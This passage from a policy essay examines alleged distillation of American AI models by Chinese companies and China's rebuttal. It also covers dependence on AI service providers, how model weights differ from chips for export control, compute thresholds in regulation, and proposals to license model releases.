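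The quantities alone are not enough to judge how much the Chinese models gained. If each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But good examples of reasoning or programming can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text, especially in the later stages of training. Distillation could have helped considerably, but these figures are not enough to conclude that it was the core of any company's strategy.

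Some of the advisory's details also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong. The conflict does not refute the general accusation, since several American companies have reported, based on their own records, that their models were distilled.

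China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's longer response. The ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

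The agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to companies that hide who they are and break the provider's terms. The commerce ministry defends distillation in general and does not address that objection. An American company that distils a published Chinese model usually has no such terms to break. The ministry's argument about motive is stronger, because American developers have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from learning from their models, whatever the risk to national security.

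Distillation, like chip smuggling, gets around a restriction through false customers and intermediaries. But it copies only some of a model's abilities, whereas a smuggler delivers the whole chip. Distillation is also hard to prevent completely, since a provider has to show customers the answers they pay for. According to the agencies, Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released nine months after introducing its ownership test.

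### The fear of being cut off

A foreign company that builds its business on an American model depends on its provider and the US government for continued access. Customers of ordinary software services have already faced this risk. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

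A refiner that loses its email service still has its data and can move to another provider. Replacing an AI model can be harder because another model will behave differently, so a company may have to rewrite its instructions and test everything again. If the model writes the company's software or answers its customers, even a short interruption could be expensive.

Foreign users also reveal more to a model provider than to a chipmaker. A chip licence application shows the US government who wants to buy and how much, while a model provider may receive a customer's documents, code and plans. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect could therefore be much stronger for services, although contracts and privacy laws limit what a provider may do with the data.

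This gives foreign governments and companies a reason to prefer published weights, which nobody can withdraw. They may accept a somewhat weaker model if they can run it on their own computers. Washington or the providers could therefore push customers towards Chinese open-weight models by cutting off access often, much as Jensen Huang warned that chip controls would push developers towards Huawei. Switching models is easier than switching chips, because a customer can download a replacement the same day if it has enough chips to run it.

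### Where models differ from chips

Chips cost thousands of dollars each to make, and a smuggler has to move every one. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so one stolen copy can supply any number of users. A control on weights therefore has to prevent the first leak, while a chip control can still work if some chips are smuggled.

Competitors also catch up much faster in models than in chips. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, while China's EUV prototype has not yet made a chip. A closed model therefore fails one of the four tests for a chokepoint, because a newcomer does not need years to replace it.

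A lead of a few months can still be valuable. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can give the companies that maintain the software access before attackers have anything comparable. Those companies can fix the flaws, and the fixes remain useful after competitors catch up. Restricting access makes more sense for this purpose than for keeping a country permanently behind.

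A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even that temporary control. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and cannot recall downloaded copies. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability in the model, Moonshot can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Providing a model as a service gives the provider more control than selling chips, because the provider can cut off access at once. H200s that have reached China will keep working for years whatever Washington decides. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the 2024 ban, but a customer cannot stockpile future access to a model. The nearest equivalent is to save the model's answers for distillation.

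Running a leaked model still takes chips. In the earlier example of a model with 100 GB of active weights, each H200 serves 40 users at once, so serving a million people at once would take 25,000 chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a country can serve with a copied model. They do little against a small group that needs to run only one copy, which may be enough for a cyberattack.

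### Whether compute thresholds go out of date

Several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and its developer has to assess and reduce them. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and a high threshold exempts almost all of them.

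The main objection is that a fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of danger every year. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 9). In five years it will need about 4 × 10²³, which 100 H100s could perform in four months. Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the problem worse because the new model's count may leave out the computing used to train the stronger model.

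Supporters reply that a threshold does not have to catch every later copy. New abilities usually appear first in the models that took the most compute to train, so regulators can use a threshold to identify which developers to question and which models to test. By the time similar models can be trained with less compute, governments and defenders have had time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of their approach and recommend that governments review the controls periodically.

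Regulators have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Raising it limits the rules to the few developers with the strongest models, but lets older abilities spread. Lowering it to keep one dangerous ability covered would soon bring universities and small companies under the rules. Thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to choose which new models need testing, but a poor way to permanently keep an ability from spreading.

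### Proposals to license releases

Some US lawmakers want the government to approve powerful AI models before their public release. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced models. In 2026 Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress has passed neither proposal. China already requires companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion.

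Officials can order the provider of an approved service to add safeguards or withdraw it, but they cannot recall a model's weights after publication, which is an argument for stricter tests beforehand. Yet strict American rules would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing a comparable model. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, an American licence could prevent a dangerous release only while American developers were ahead.
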